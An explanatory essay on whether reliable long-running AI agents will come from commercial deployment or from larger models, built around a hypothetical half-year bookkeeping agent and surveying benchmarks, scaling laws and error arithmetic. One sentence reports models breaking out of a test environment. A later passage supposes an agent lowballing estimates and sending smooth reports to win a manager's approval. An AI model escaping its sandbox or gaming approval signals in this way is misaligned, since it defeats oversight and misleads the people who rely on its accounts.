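# Will reliable long-running AI agents come from commercial use or from bigger models?

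## What is being disputed

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool (a browser, a spreadsheet, a command line), reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. Agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, but they fail far more often on long tasks than on short ones. The people who build and study them disagree about what will fix this. Some think commercial use will. On this view, customers pay for agents that stay on task, and records of real work give developers data to train on. Others think agents will become reliable as models become more capable in general, and that this comes from more computing power, more data and larger models.

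Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds at tasks it is able to do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. It can lag far behind ability. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models eight times on each of 160 bookkeeping tasks written by experienced accountants. The best model got 21.5% of the tasks fully correct at least once in eight attempts, but no model got more than 2.6% fully correct in all eight. The marking was strict, since missing one item out of an average of about fourteen failed the attempt, but one missed item also matters in a company's books.

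### Six months of accounts

Suppose a company has an agent do its monthly accounts from January to June. Every month the agent matches bank records to the ledger, posts invoices, estimates costs that haven't been billed yet (accruals) and reports the result to the managers. Each job is routine, but June's books depend on everything the agent has done since January. To do this work through June, the agent needs three abilities.

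The agent has to sustain attention, which means keeping track of its goal and the facts it has found over hundreds of steps. Early in the January close, it notices a $4,800 payment with no matching invoice. This helps only if the agent records the payment correctly in the entry it posts at the end. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the developer's own account of the accounting test, describes a model that spots a discrepancy early in a single month's close and then omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry.

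A long-running agent has to learn from outcomes that arrive late. Suppose that in February it estimates a contractor's unbilled work at $9,000, and in May the bill comes to $14,000. To estimate better in June, the agent must trace the $5,000 gap back to its reasoning in February, past everything else it did in between. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier decisions caused a later outcome.

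Some business simulations build in such delays. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put eleven models in charge of a simulated firm's finances for 132 months. Each month the agent could close the books, ask for capital or do nothing, and any money it raised took one to six months to arrive. Only 16% of the runs reached the end without running out of cash. Poor foresight or bad luck can end a run as easily as a failure to learn, so this figure doesn't measure learning alone. *CEO-Bench* (2026), another business simulation, requires large investments that pay back only much later.

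The agent also has to adapt incrementally, changing one habit without disturbing the rest. In April the company offers some customers yearly billing. A $12,000 payment from one of them now counts as $1,000 of revenue in each of twelve months, while monthly payments still need the old treatment and payroll needs no change. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a simulated start-up that runs for a year. When the agent accepts a job from about a third of the clients, the simulator inflates the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own history of failures. A sensible agent would drop them as it identified them and keep the others. Half of the twelve models accepted jobs from these clients at a higher rate than if they had chosen at random.

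Each of these tests covers part of the half-year job. The accounting tasks stop at one month-end, and the simulators run for years but replace the ledger with a short list of commands. AccountingBench comes closer. The New York team Penrose Labs built it on a year of a real business's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*.

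### Where a model's abilities come from

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes pretraining as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The accounts agent gets its general knowledge from this stage, including what an accrual is, what a bank statement looks like and how managers prefer bad news to be presented.

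In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers mostly train agents this way before release, on simulated tasks. Each task combines a resettable practice environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a goal that software can check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and put the usual price of one task at $200 to $2,000.

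Long tasks are hard to use in this kind of training. Widely used RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time before a task was worth using. If a model never got six months of accounts right, the developer would have to split the job into parts or give credit for partial progress to train on it.

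In-context learning is adapting to information in the current session without changing the model's weights. If a manager tells an agent in the morning to book freight under cost of sales, the agent can do so all day, but it loses the instruction when the session ends unless something stores it. Continual learning is learning that continues after release without erasing earlier skills. Today's language models mostly don't learn this way through their weights, which stay frozen once training ends, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out.

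Developers can also change the software around the model or the model's internal design. The software, called the harness or, in many sources, the scaffold, supplies tools, context, memory and checks, and developers can replace it while keeping the same model. Benchek and colleagues built a harness with the company Ramp that blocks repeated identical tool calls, checks the details of each call before running it, and assigns narrow tasks to subordinate agents. The internal design, called the architecture, includes how the model stores and updates what it learns, and changing it requires training a new model. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which is built around a mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most.

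### Task length, context length and memory

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that the field confuses task length, context length and memory. Task length is a property of the task, and they measure it in steps. The widely quoted time horizon instead measures it by how long a skilled human would take, and gives the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours fails half of ten-hour tasks, which is too many to call it reliable at that length. Context length is a property of the model, the amount of text it can take in at once. Memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session remains available later, whether in the text before the model, in a file of notes or in the weights.

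The length of an agent's context and the length of the job it can do vary independently. An agent with a short context could keep the books for half a year if it took good notes, while one with an enormous context could fail if it started each month with no record of the earlier ones. YC-Bench cut the agent's conversation down to the latest 20 turns and gave it a scratchpad whose contents reappeared at every turn, so the agent soon lost anything it didn't write there. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. That is a correlation across a dozen models, and better models may simply take better notes. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a longer context will cure lost attention.

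### Two channels of deployment pressure

Deployment pressure is the effect of commercial use on AI systems. It works through two channels that arguments about it often blur.

One way commercial use could improve agents is through demand, because what customers will pay for influences what developers build. Barber and Denain found that developers first wanted practice tasks in mathematics and code, but that their demand for tasks based on enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was growing fast. One founder told them that AI companies are guided by what is valuable and what they can quantify. Customer demand could therefore lead developers to build a much better accounting agent without training on any customer's ledgers.

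The other channel is learning from use, in which real work and its outcomes change a system's weights or stored memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a mild and common version, where developers gather feedback after release and use it to keep fine-tuning the model. Some companies sell a more direct version. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets a customer connect a freely available model to its own work applications, collects data on how well the model performs there, and retrains it automatically.

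Learning from real use can overlap with simulated practice. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. The model then practises in simulation on problems that real programmers had. To know how much the real use contributed, we would need to know whether invented problems would have worked as well.

Commercial demand also funds bigger models. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that it trained its newest flagship model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far. Companies do not spend on that scale without expecting customers. A firm that wants its books closed on time gives a developer as much reason to train a bigger model as to build accounting exercises. The effects of deployment and scale are therefore hard to separate, and both camps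 can claim the credit if the next model is better at bookkeeping.

### Four explanations

The quarrel becomes easier to settle if one asks what changed in the system when its reliability improved. There are four main candidates.

| Explanation | What changes | Why the half-year accounts might improve |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | Model size, data and computing power in the first stage of training | The model makes fewer mistakes at each step and has a better grasp of the business |
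| More RL on simulated tasks | The weights, through practice before release | The model has closed the books of many invented companies |
| Changed design | The harness or the architecture | Better notes and checks preserve January's discrepancy, or a new kind of model stores lessons as it works |
| Learning from use | The weights or the stored memory, through real work | May's bill corrects the way the agent makes its estimates |

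Nothing stops a developer from doing all four at once, and that is a large part of why the evidence is hard to read.

The strong version of the case for commercial use is that agents will not work reliably for months at a time until they learn from real work, because no developer can simulate outcomes that arrive so late and vary so much. The moderate version is easier to defend. It accepts that scale helps a great deal, but adds that commercial demand directs developers to the right problems and that real use teaches some lessons more efficiently than anything else could.

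The strong form of the case for scale is that larger pretraining alone will make agents reliable, without RL, new designs or customers' records. The moderate form is that scale, including RL and extra computing at the time of use, will make them reliable, and that learning from use will add only minor improvements. Some prominent researchers accept neither form. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI and hopes a different architecture will, so his view falls under changed design.

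Leading developers do not act as if they believe the extreme position, "pretraining alone". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safety rules after its models had broken out of a test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the training still on hold included the company's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs". OpenAI restarted its large RL run on August 28. Spending shows what these companies expect to work, which is weaker evidence than a result.

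Han and colleagues found evidence against the extreme position that size is enough. In their simulated firm, a model with 9 billion weights significantly outperformed its counterpart with 397 billion. The result comes from one pair of models in one simulator, and it is much weaker evidence against the idea that size helps.

Moderates on the two sides disagree less than the slogans suggest. Both accept RL on simulated tasks, and both can accept that what customers pay for determines which tasks developers simulate. They still disagree about whether the contractor's bill in May, along with a great many cases like it, can teach an agent something that a developer could not have invented in advance.

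## The arguments for learning from use and for larger models

The case for commercial use is older than today's language models. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considered a proposal to keep AI safe by building systems that only give advice and leave every action to a person. He expected such systems to fail in the market. They work no faster than the person who reads their advice, so a firm that lets its software act can undercut one that doesn't. A company whose software only suggests journal entries, for example, must also pay a bookkeeper to post them.

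Gwern also thought that agents would become smarter than systems that only give advice, and would eventually give better advice too, because a system that learns to choose actions can apply the same skill to its own thinking and training. It can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, and which experiment to run next.

Gwern's essay explains well why companies now sell agents. It explains less well how agents would become reliable, since a customer may happily pay for a cheap agent that is wrong one time in twenty. In a 2024 interview, Gwern also supported the scaling view that deep learning advances through computing power, data, and trial and error. The two positions are compatible, because economic pressure could explain why people build agents while scale explains how good the agents get.

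### Learning from experience

The best-known argument for learning from use is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They argued that developers are running out of good human text, and that a model trained to imitate people will struggle to go beyond what people know. Further progress would have to come from data that agents generate themselves, by acting and observing the results. Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience rather than a series of unconnected conversations, and would retain what it learned over months. Its rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as profits or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an answer looks right.

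One of their main examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated some 100 million more by practising against a proof checker. The checker judges each proof instantly and reliably, and the system can attempt the same theorem any number of times. AlphaProof is strong evidence for RL, but it learned from simulated practice in ideal conditions, so it does little to show that agents need customers.

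In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning". He says that all learning is continual, and that the rest of the field has become strange by treating training as a separate phase.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) state the argument more exactly in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They criticise the "train-then-fix" habit, in which developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has slipped. They argue that the best agent never stops learning if the environment is too complex to master before release and some reward signal is still available afterwards. A program that already plays perfect checkers has mastered its environment, so it can stay frozen.

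They list four ways the world can diverge from what a frozen agent learned, and all four could cause problems in the half-year accounts. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a supplier starts sending invoices in a new form because the agent kept querying the old ones. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as a new tax rule. Managers change their goals, perhaps from closing the books quickly to keeping tight control of cash. Eventually, something also happens that the agent's training, being finite, did not cover.

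The clearest commercial case for learning from use is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft tested the system at length before launching it worldwide, partly because people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can alter itself. The company estimated that the algorithm brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. However, Lyft can get a reward signal easily because it soon finds out whether a match worked. A signal is much harder to get for an estimate that turns out wrong three months later.

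### Skills that cannot be rehearsed

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has hosted several people in this dispute, has made the fullest case for learning from use in language models. Patel (2025) began with his own experience of spending over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better. If he rewrote one of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were often good, but the improvement lasted only until the session ended.

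Patel compared the usual remedy, better written instructions, to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before her own first attempt. He thinks no set of notes would produce a saxophonist, because learning to play takes practice.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need special practice for every program they will ever use. Patel therefore argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this practice pointless, or they won't, which means human-level AI is not close.

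This dilemma is overstated. A company can sell an agent that can use Excel today, whatever it expects of models in three years, and it pays for the training once for all its customers. Patel accepts this for common tools. His argument is stronger for skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him at a dinner that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. It would be, but building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, would cost more than it was worth.

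By mid-2026 Patel had a more general explanation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* asks why agents had improved so slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs, even though software can easily check whether, for example, an order went through. He argues that a skill must be not only checkable but also easy to repeat many times in simulation, a property he calls "grindability". To train a model on code, a developer makes a thousand identical copies of a software project and has a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them.

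The argument for learning from use is that models learn very little from each attempt during training, so they need a great many attempts at the same task. This requires a copy of the world that can be reset. No such copy exists for some of the most valuable work, such as building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign, and the results may take months or years to arrive. On this argument, models will stay weak at such work until they can learn from a few real attempts.

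Computer use is weak evidence for this, as Patel partly admits. Repeatability may not be the main reason for the slow progress, because pretraining also includes far less visual material than text, and video quickly fills a model's context. He also expects the difficulty to shrink once AI can write faithful copies of popular programs, so his case rests on work that nobody can copy at all. Bookkeeping can be copied in part. A developer can copy a ledger perfectly and invent any number of late bills, but it is harder to say whether invented contractors are late in the same ways as real ones.

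In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel still held that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people while it had to pass written notes from one session to the next. He now also argues that replacing a model that had worked at a company for months would be like dismissing an experienced employee, so its developer could charge more. Developers would therefore offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and might withhold their best models from those who refused. Patel also now expects the leading developer to pull further ahead. In December 2025, he thought rivals would soon copy any such advance, and pointed out that similar feedback loops had done little to reduce competition in the past.

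### How much a late outcome can teach

A calculation with invented quantities shows why delay matters so much in Patel's argument. Suppose the company judges its accounts agent by one number at the end of June, and T decisions feed into that number. Each decision adds its own random variation, with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). To find out whether one habit, such as estimating contractors' bills a little higher, improves the final number by an amount d, the company has the agent work n half-years with the habit and n without it, and compares the two averages.

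If the decisions are independent, their variances add up, and the result of one half-year has variance Tσ². The difference between the two averages then has variance 2Tσ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. A common rule of thumb asks for an effect of at least two standard errors. Setting d equal to 2√(2Tσ²/n) and solving for n gives

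n = 8Tσ²/d²

half-years in each arm of the comparison. Let d equal σ, so that the habit matters as much as the typical variation from one decision. With T = 10, the company needs 80 half-years per arm. With T = 1,000 it needs 8,000, and the two arms together come to 8,000 years of bookkeeping. Even this is generous, since a true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time. Real decisions aren't independent either. An error in January's closing balance carries into every later month.

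Developers can reduce this number. They can use an intermediate reward, which measures something closer to the decision. If the company compares each estimate with the contractor's eventual bill, and only ten decisions affect the gap, the requirement falls back to 80. Developers can also use a learned value estimate, which predicts the final result from the present state of the books. By comparing the prediction before and after a decision, they can ignore much of what happens later. If this removes 90% of the unrelated variation, 8,000 becomes 800. But the value estimate needs training data too, and the agent learns the wrong lessons if the estimate is bad. Developers can also vary many habits at random within the same runs, which lets them test a thousand habits without running a separate experiment for each.

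A human accountant would instead open the May bill, see that it covers work done in February, and look up why she had put down $9,000. She can learn from one case because she understands how estimates and bills are related. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's first essay, counts this kind of diagnosis as part of sample efficiency, or how much one learns from each example. He thinks current models are worse than people at this and at judging their own work, but that the difference is one of degree and models are improving at both. If he is right, a more capable model could learn the lesson from a single bill, which would support the argument for larger models.

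The calculation also suggests that only commercial use could provide this much experience quickly. One company would need thousands of years to collect 16,000 half-years of accounts, but a developer with 16,000 client companies could collect them in six months. The developer would have to allow for differences between the companies and persuade them to let an agent try different ways of keeping their books. The gains would also diminish. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work but doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed.

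### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling laws

The best-known text in favor of scale is also by Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers made quick gains by building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power later overtook those programs. Many people have since read the essay as advice to build larger language models.

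According to Patel's account in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Sutton takes *The Bitter Lesson* to favour techniques that can turn ever more computing power into learning. He considers language models a poor example because they use most of their computing power after release, when they learn nothing, and even their RL takes place in environments that people built. Supporters of larger models and of learning from use can therefore both cite the essay, which recommends learning over hand-built knowledge but does not settle whether the learning should stop at release.

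The scaling laws are more specific. Researchers measure a language model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and find that the loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a much-used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

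N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. A and B are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Such a law appeals to developers because they can use it to estimate in advance how much a larger training run will reduce the loss, and so far lower loss has tended to bring abilities that nobody trained for individually.

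Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses the same formula to argue against the idea that size will give models a human ability to learn from little data. For a given budget, the best mix of size and data leaves the size term at about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. Because the data term is inversely proportional to D^0.28, the model could reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. A tenfold reduction would still leave models needing roughly 5,000 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person.

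The algebra is right, but the formula only describes how a model learns to predict text from scratch. It doesn't describe how fast a trained model picks up a new client's habits within a session, which the accounts agent has to do. The size of the human advantage is also open to dispute. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that people can seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while pretraining mostly feeds a model text that others wrote. Some of the gap may therefore be due to what models are given to learn from.

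Patel himself gives the best reply to his complaint that training is wasteful. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would not be worth training, but a model does that reading once and is then used in billions of sessions. For tasks that come up everywhere, such as matching payments to invoices, wasteful training can still be very profitable.

### Learning how to learn

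Defenders of scale need more than this, because the half-year accounts also contain things that come up nowhere else. They answer that varied training teaches a model how to learn. As Patel describes the bet, developers train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments. No single trick works in all of them, so the model picks up general habits, such as recovering from errors, making progress on vague requests and figuring out unfamiliar tools. On this view, training is still slow and wasteful, but it produces a model that learns quickly from whatever is in front of it.

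Patel calls it an open question whether the habits will carry over that far, and thinks the market for training data is a bad sign. Firms that supply AI companies advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes. He suggests that developers wouldn't need training data for so many narrow skills if models were picking up general habits on their own. The market is only weak evidence of this, because a company whose customers want polished Word files will buy the data even if its models would have picked up the skill without it a year later.

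A related worry concerns work that is new to everyone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes a "paradigm tax" on AI that does research. Such a system would start with a large body of human writing about existing techniques, but when it discovered a new one, there would be no textbooks or code to learn it from. It could generate millions of practice examples for itself, but that would take time. An agent doing the accounts for a company that invents a new way of charging its customers would face the same problem, and would have only until the accounts are due at the end of the month to practice.

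### Half a year in the context window

If a model learns well from its context, developers may not need to change its weights after release. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary, and Patel raises the idea of fitting those six months into the context. He estimates that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. Over 125 eight-hour working days, that comes to two million words, or nearly three million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year, so length alone should not be an obstacle for long. However, an agent that reads raw ledgers and screens would fill its context faster than Patel's estimate implies. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts will be slow and expensive to run without much better hardware and algorithms.

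Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes this side in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks Patel has confused a useful result with the human way of getting it. He points to aeroplanes, which came from improving on the Wright brothers' machine rather than from building a better bird. Language models already reason, though not as people do, and Lambert says systems built on them will likewise come to learn continually in their own way. He says they already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he had found ChatGPT's memory feature much improved. In his view, "all we need to do is keep scaling systems".

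Lambert's "systems" include better harnesses and contexts as well as better models, so his reply defends the moderate case for scale but doesn't support the claim that larger pretraining is enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, similarly argues, with fair confidence, that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but the accompanying training scheme is only an untested sketch.

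In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi responds to Patel's examples. Patel had complained that the coding agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after condensing its session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for it. Zvi answers that a programmer would write the reason in a comment next to the code, and so could the agent. He replies to Patel's saxophone example that a model can draw on millions of tokens of notes, write tools for itself and restart the same student in the same state as often as it likes. He also denies that feedback on long tasks must be slow, since a tax return breaks down into small steps, and an accountant or another AI can check nearly all of them immediately.

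Zvi's argument is persuasive for work that people already do in writing, which includes most bookkeeping. An agent can attach a note explaining February's estimate and find it again in May. But breaking up the task doesn't help with the estimate itself. In February nobody can check whether $9,000 is right, because the contractor hasn't sent the bill. A reviewer can only check whether the estimate was reasonable given what was known then.

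Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, raises a deeper objection in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argues that a model can only use its context to choose among the ideas it is able to form, so more context will not supply an idea far outside that range. The objection is strongest for new science and weaker for a company's accounts, which rarely require an idea that no accountant has had.

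Patel also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told him that performance may drop if developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use it with long ones. Patel thinks this suggests that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, let alone for building a company from nothing. He says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about context length, not task length. Patel's complaint about growing piles of notes is stronger. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. A model that merely stores every session has more and more to search and may understand none of it better.

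### Doubts about scale from people who do not favour commerce

Some well-known critics of scaling also offer little support for the case for learning from commercial use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expects progress to depend on new ideas, which need not come from customers' data.

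Sutskever has also said that RL yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses, according to a forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, quantifies a similar doubt. When RL makes up 1% of the computing in a training run, using ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL makes up half of the run, ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5, and a hundred times as much by about 50. Developers got their early gains from RL while it was still a small share of the total. Ord estimated, in a passage that Patel quotes, that an improvement like the step from one GPT generation to the next would take something like a million times as much RL computing.

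That estimate comes from a few charts that OpenAI published for its o-series, an early family of models trained to reason at length before answering. A better training method could change it a great deal. The point about shares of the budget is more certain because it is only arithmetic. It is a reason to doubt that more of the same RL will be enough to make agents reliable. Learning from real use doesn't reduce the compute needed, because an agent that learns from customers' work by RL also needs compute for every update.

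Yann LeCun blames the architecture. According to Transformer, he wants models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, without irrelevant detail, rather than the exact next word, as a language model does. A second system alongside would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons elsewhere. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on models that can predict the effects of an action. If that worked for business as well as for robots, an agent could compare the likely results of two estimates before posting either. For now, such simulated planning is limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

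### Demand without a method

The argument from commercial use is weakest where it infers what developers can build from what customers want. In robotics, for example, people can learn to steer a robot arm remotely within hours, so the hardware is good enough for a lot of paid work. Patel thinks robots that learned as people do would create an enormous industry, but nobody has developed the learning algorithm for them despite the money on offer.

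Weight updates after release have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the usual results as forgetting or very small changes. Promising training methods can also backfire. In one, a model acts as its own teacher after the developer gives it extra information, such as the solution to a problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that this worsened the performance of models that reason before answering.

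Greenblatt suspected in 2025 that developers had put little effort into learning from use because other improvements were easier. He said agents at the time could not match three hours of a programmer's work, and usually failed because they were confused or had poor agent skills, not because they could not learn on the job. Agents have since got well past three hours on some tasks. If he was right about developers' priorities, they now have more reason to work on learning from use, and the next few years will be a fairer test of how much commercial demand can advance it.

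Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects learning from use to start clumsily, with developers adding a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, on more and more data from real work, until automated researchers find something better. Patel finds it hard to believe that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover how to build that ability. But he and Kokotajlo could both be partly right, since frequent fine-tuning might pay for itself on invoices even if it costs too much for one laboratory's slides.

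Even if the method works, agents would learn whatever the signal rewards, and the signals that businesses can collect most easily come early. Behdin and colleagues give three examples of feedback that continues after release: whether users engage with a recommendation, whether a ride is completed and whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Cursor's code-completion system, which they present as a success, learns from whether programmers accept each suggestion. An accounts agent trained this way would learn what gets a manager to approve the February books in February. A low estimate of the contractor's bill makes the month look better and may win approval faster. The actual bill in May would correct the agent only if someone had arranged to include it in the training feedback.

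Training on approval could also change the manager. Behdin and colleagues note that a recommendation system changes what its users like by repeatedly suggesting certain content. Similarly, a manager who gets smooth, confident reports every month may stop reading them closely, and the agent's reward would then depend even less on whether the books are accurate. Customers can pay for good outcomes as well as for quick approval, but they have to measure those outcomes, keep records that link them to earlier decisions, and wait.

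### Practice that does not carry over

The case for scale has a similar gap, between simulated tasks and work that nobody can reset. Robotics researchers call it the sim-to-real gap. Behdin and colleagues describe how robots trained purely in simulation often fail in the physical world, because simulators get friction, lighting and sensor timing slightly wrong, and because real parts wear out. The standard remedy is to vary the simulation so widely that real conditions fall within the range the robot has trained on. Training an agent in thousands of different environments follows the same idea. This helps, but it still assumes that the developer can guess in advance how much real conditions will differ from the simulation.

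Robotics suggests how training might be divided between simulation and real practice. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which better transfer from simulation cut the real attempts needed to learn grasping by more than 99%, from 580,000 to 5,000, but did not eliminate them. A developer can simulate a ledger far more accurately than friction, so an accounts agent may need proportionally less real practice than a robot does. The remaining practice would teach it about people, such as which contractors bill late and which managers want early notice of it.

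## How errors accumulate, and what model size changes

Part of the case for larger models comes from how errors accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a task of t steps is p^t. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 13% of 200-step tasks.

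The same reasoning gives the agent's horizon H at a chosen success rate s, counted in steps rather than human working time. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 0.999 gives about 693. When accuracy is this close to 1, the horizon is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long.

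| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

### One formula, two conclusions

Pessimists use this formula to argue that errors compound. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 deck with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one word fragment at a time and bases each on the text so far, so on this argument a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong somewhere.

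Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew the opposite lesson. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again. A test of short questions would barely register either gain, so progress could seem to stall while agents were becoming able to finish much longer tasks. They add that employers often pay people for their time, so an agent's economic value may depend on how long a task it can complete.

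The formula doesn't show how much larger a model must be to gain another half-point of accuracy. In the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited model size takes nearly eight times as many weights. If errors per step fell in the same proportion, which is only a guess, each doubling of the horizon would need a model about eight times as large.

If the half-year accounts take 6,000 steps and any error ruins them, an agent can average no more than one error in about 8,700 steps to have an even chance of success, and one in about 117,000 to have a 95% chance. No human bookkeeper is that accurate. Companies still get usable accounts because bookkeepers find and correct their mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

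It assumes that an agent never corrects itself, that its accuracy stays constant, and that its errors are independent. Correction alone can change the result substantially. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693 even though it errs just as often.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. An uncorrected error therefore doesn't always ruin a task. Easier tasks may allow both more recovery and more success, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused the higher completion rate.

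It is also unclear what should count as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed only two things in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Mistakes in most of the other actions might have made no difference to anyone.

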